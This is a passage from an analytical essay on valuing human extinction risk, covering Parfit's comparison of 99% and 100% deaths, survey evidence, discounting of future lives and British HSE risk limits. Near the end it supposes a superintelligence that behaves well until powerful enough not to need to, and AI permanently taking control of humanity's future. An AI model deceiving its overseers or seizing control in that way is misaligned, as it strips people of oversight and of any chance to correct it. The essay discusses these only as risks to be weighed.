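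Some economists also care about inequality in people's final outcomes, which can even make a shared risk look better than a scattered one. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) proposes finding, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averaging those levels over the outcomes. Suppose being alive scores 1, being dead scores 0, and a square-root formula penalises inequality. The shared hazard then scores 0.9999, because everyone survives with that probability and otherwise everyone dies. With the disease, 99.99% of people are alive at the end of the year and the rest are dead, which scores 0.9999 squared, or about 0.9998, so the loss is twice as large as with the shared hazard.

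Fleurbaey argues that a population whose members all share one fate is like a single person taking a risk. He suggests that people who disagree are really worried that a catastrophe for one generation would threaten the existence of the next. We can test this by imagining that nobody will be born again. For that last generation, a shared 1 in 10,000 risk isn't obviously worse than separate risks of the same size, and it might be better. If so, the main reason to fear dying together is the loss of the future, and treating dying together and losing the future as separate objections would count the same loss twice. Fleurbaey's model can't measure that loss because it assumes a fixed population.

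Surveys don't show much aversion to shared deaths as such, which fits the review HSE commissioned. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about lives. People leaned towards accepting catastrophes in 13 of them and against in three, and the other three were mixed. In one study of the London Underground, 20% of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

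These results are a weak guide to extinction. Most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the answers change easily with the wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% preferred the certain result, but when they were described as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. People also seem to feel less for each additional victim as the numbers grow, so they may tolerate large disasters partly because they fail to grasp their scale.

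A better reason to give large disasters extra weight is that they can damage the society survivors depend on. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that losing 200 million Americans, about two-thirds of the population, would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200. The survivors would presumably lose hospitals, farms and government as well as the people who died. This is a strong argument that expected deaths may understate the harm from disasters that leave survivors, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because there would be no survivors.

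### The last 1%

The best-known argument that extinction is different in kind comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If harm is measured in deaths, nearly all of it comes from the step between peace and the 99% war. With today's population, that step adds 7.92 billion deaths, while the step to 100% adds another 80 million. On an F-N diagram, the two wars are 0.004 of a tenfold step apart, far less than the width of a printed line. Parfit nevertheless thought the step from 99% to 100% was the greater loss, because only the total war ends human history.

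His verdict depends on whether the survivors recover. The 99% war would leave 80 million people. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 460 years. If they died out within a generation, the 99% war would also end in extinction, only more slowly.

This condition can be written as a formula. Let q be the chance that the survivors rebuild, and let V be the value of humanity's whole future, measured in billions of deaths that would be equally bad. The step from peace to the 99% war then costs 7.92 + (1 − q)V, and the step from there to total extinction costs 0.08 + qV. The last step is worse if:

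(2q − 1) × V > 7.84

If recovery is certain, Parfit is right as long as the future is worth more than 7.84 billion lives, slightly less than the number of people alive now. With a 75% chance of recovery, that threshold doubles. If the chance of recovery is 50% or less, Parfit's verdict fails however valuable the future is, because the 99% war destroys at least half of the future's expected value.

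V can include more than future people's happiness. Sagan also listed culture, science and the significance of our ancestors' lives among the things extinction would destroy. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people could still agree with Parfit for these reasons.

### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested the prediction with 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and the 99% with 80%, to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Participants ranked no catastrophe, 80% dying and 100% dying from best to worst. Those who gave that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

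Schubert and colleagues varied the question for different random groups. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded people to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth described a future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would reach unless everyone died. The percentages are of those who found the step from 80% to 100% greater:

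| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit's prediction was right for the basic question. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims, which makes 80% dying seem nearly as bad as 100%, and that they forget about the long term. The zebra results support the point about victims, as do the sterility results in Britain. The sterility results in the United States support it less clearly, because the difference from the basic question could be due to chance.

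The version with the very good future had a large effect, roughly as the formula for Parfit's comparison predicts. Participants read that humanity would recover, which sets q to 1, and that the future would be excellent, which makes V large. They also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The basic question didn't mention this, so it may explain part of the effect. A third of the students who got the basic question didn't rank the outcomes in the expected order, so they never said which step was greater.

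Another 71 people, who all considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, answered very differently. Among those who gave the expected order, 86% agreed with Parfit on the basic question. People who already held his view would be more likely to choose that cause, so this doesn't show that knowing more about the risk leads people to his view.

The same team ran the repeats with American and student samples, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked a simpler question in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% of people said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and between 6% and 9% said it would be good. In a preliminary study by Schubert and colleagues, a somewhat higher share of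 Americans, 78%, called extinction bad.

Coleman and colleagues also asked people for reasons. The three reasons people endorsed most strongly were the pain of the people dying, the loss of all human progress, and a failure of our duty to protect future generations. The last two do not appear in a count of deaths.

Yet people don't act as though those losses outweigh everything else. About 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30% before reducing it should come first. A 30% chance means 2.4 billion expected deaths. A lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying probabilities by consequences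 didn't change people's priorities.

### People who would never be born

Parfit, Bostrom and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), all argue that most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, by an organisation that gives careers advice, accordingly calls a count of expected deaths a "huge underestimate". It quotes a calculation by Sagan, which is easy to redo with today's population. If 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 100 years, 80 million people are born each year. Sagan took 10 million years as a typical lifespan for a successful species:

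80 million births a year × 10 million years = 800 trillion people

Extinction would therefore prevent 100,000 future lives for every person it killed. Even the sceptic's estimate, which gives 80 expected deaths a year, implies an expected loss of 8 million future lives a year. Bostrom's "conservative" figure for humanity's future, 10 quadrillion lives or more, is over ten times larger.

The argument also assumes that the world is better if more happy people come to exist. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born can't be harmed, so the 800 trillion don't count, and the loss is the 8 billion deaths together with whatever the victims wanted for the future. The Americans in the preliminary study by Schubert and colleagues were divided over whether a new happy person makes the world better, and their average answer was 4.5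 on a scale from 1 to 7.

If everyone became sterile, humanity would end without anyone dying early, and on the person-affecting view the only loss would be the distress of the last generation. Many people find that hard to accept. Parfit also pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and therefore which children are born, so a policy that leaves the world polluted in 200 years may not make any particular person worse off. A strict person-affecting view then has trouble explaining what is wrong with the policy. But the opposing view has problems too, since it seems to imply that people have a strong moral reason to have as many happy children as they can.

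Discounting also reduces the weight given to future lives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 80 million births a year, continuing forever, are worth 80 million ÷ 0.03, or about 2.7 billion lives today. At that rate, Parfit's verdict would fail even if recovery were certain, unless something else of value in the future were counted.

Economists have good reasons to discount money, since investments grow and future people will probably be richer. Discounting lives merely because they come later is much harder to justify. At 3% a year, saving one person today would count as much as saving 2.6 million people in 500 years. A better reason to discount future lives is that humanity might not survive long enough for those people to live, which is why Stern's team used a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the future is worth 80 billion lives.

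The same reasoning can also count against people who think the danger is high. If humanity faced Hubinger's annual rate indefinitely, from AI or anything else, it would last another 95 years on average, and the expected number of future people would be only 7.6 billion. The philosopher David Thorstad has similarly argued that pessimists about extinction should think less of the future is at stake, unless they also expect the risk to fall sharply. Many do expect that. If the danger lies mainly in building the first superintelligence, a civilisation that got through that period might be safe for a very long time.

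These assumptions give very different values for the future:

| Assumption about the future | Value in lives | Compared with 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million years, no discounting | 800 trillion | 100,000 times |
| Researchers' annual rate continues for ever | 156 billion | 20 times |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 80 billion | 10 times |
| Discounted at 1% a year | 8 billion | equal |
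| Hubinger's annual rate continues for ever | 7.6 billion | slightly less |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 2.7 billion | one-third |
| Only people now alive count | 0 | nothing |

All the rows above zero assume that future lives will be good. Participants in the preliminary study expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. Someone who expected most future lives to be miserable could put a negative value on the future, so a count of deaths isn't necessarily a minimum for the harm.

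The largest value in the table also implies that, if the future contains 800 trillion people, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth as much as saving everyone now alive. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the choice between policies would depend on guesses. Some people conclude that we should do more to prevent extinction, while others take this result as a reason not to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers.

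### No agreed weight

HSE noted in 2001 that adding up different kinds of harm may require weights for which "no generally agreed values exist". Its examples included the death of a child compared with that of an elderly person, death from a dreaded cause such as cancer, and the fear of affecting future generations irreversibly. None of HSE's numerical limits includes a weight for that fear.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner did choose a weight. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he estimated the benefit of preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion by valuing each of 12 billion lives at $28 million. He set the value of a life high to reflect the horror of extinction. His figure is three and a half times the US Environmental Protection Agency's, which Rheinberger and Treich give as about $8 million. An increase of that size would be small compared with the gap between Hubinger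 and the sceptic, but using the undiscounted 800 trillion would raise the total 100,000-fold.

The extra weight given to future lives matters most for estimates that fall within the limits. Hubinger's estimate and the median researcher's exceed the British individual limit even on a person-affecting view, which gives future people no weight. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction is half the limit, and some people would think it intolerable only because of the future lives that extinction would prevent. But it isn't clear how to apply the extra weight to an individual limit, because counting future lives doesn't raise any living person's chance of dying.

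### Nobody left to correct the mistake

Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, a point that holds even for people who give no weight to future generations. Safety regulation depends heavily on learning. HSE treats evaluation as a continuing part of its work, checking whether precautions had the intended effect and whether standards of good practice are out of date.

A regulator can learn from an accident at one chemical plant and make the others safer. If each of Britain's 1,400 or so major sites had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident each year, there would be one about every three and a half years, and a regulator that had set its limit too high would soon find out. Human extinction could happen only once, and nobody would be left to learn from it.

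A safe record is also weak evidence about who is right. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger and the sceptic are equally likely to be right. After ten years without an extinction, that person should still give Hubinger a 47% chance of being right, because even on Hubinger's estimate humanity had a 90% chance of surviving.

Extinction would also remove the usual penalties for causing deaths. A company whose plant kills its neighbours can expect prosecution, compensation claims and perhaps bankruptcy, which gives it a reason to be careful. After an extinction, nobody could sue or pay. AI developers would die too, which gives them some reason for caution. But at the American value of a statistical life, a developer would pay only $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is very little compared with the profits at stake, and the figure excludes the deaths of the other 8 billion people.

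HSE's idea of societal concern also fits extinction poorly, because nobody would be left to respond politically or lose trust in the regulator. A regulator who judged disasters only by their political aftermath would be more troubled by an explosion that killed 50 people than by human extinction.

This affects how regulators should use a limit, though it doesn't show that an extinction is worse than 8 billion deaths. Regulators can't set a provisional limit and tighten it after the first disaster, so they would have to rely on wide margins and on lessons from smaller accidents and near misses. Those lessons could be useful if an extinction would have the same causes as the smaller failures, but they would help much less if the danger came from a superintelligence that behaved well until it was powerful enough not to need to.

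### Catastrophes without deaths

A count of deaths can also leave out a catastrophe completely. If humanity permanently lost control of its future to AI but nobody died, the share killed, s, would be zero. Expected deaths and individual risk would be zero too, and there would be nothing to plot on an F-N diagram. Universal sterility would give the same result, even though it would end the species. A count of life-years might even rise if the AI systems in charge kept people healthy for longer.

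British regulators might not tolerate such a risk even if the result is zero. HSE has proposed numerical criteria only for "very limited categories of risk", such as risks of death, and leaves other harms to judgement.

One way to include disempowerment is to give it a weight, w, from 0 (life is no worse than now) to 1 (the loss is as bad as death). In the earlier case, half of the researchers' 5% is disempowerment that kills nobody, which leaves 200 million expected deaths from extinction. If w is 0.1, disempowerment adds the equivalent of 20 million deaths, and if w is 0.5, it adds 100 million. These totals cover only people alive today. Permanent disempowerment would also affect everyone born later, and even people who give no weight to those who are never born may care about the generations who would live under it.

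No survey has established what w should be, and people would probably disagree about it for good reasons. Some might barely notice a loss of political control if they were safe and comfortable. Others would rather die than live that way. For them w is 1, which brings the total back to 400 million.
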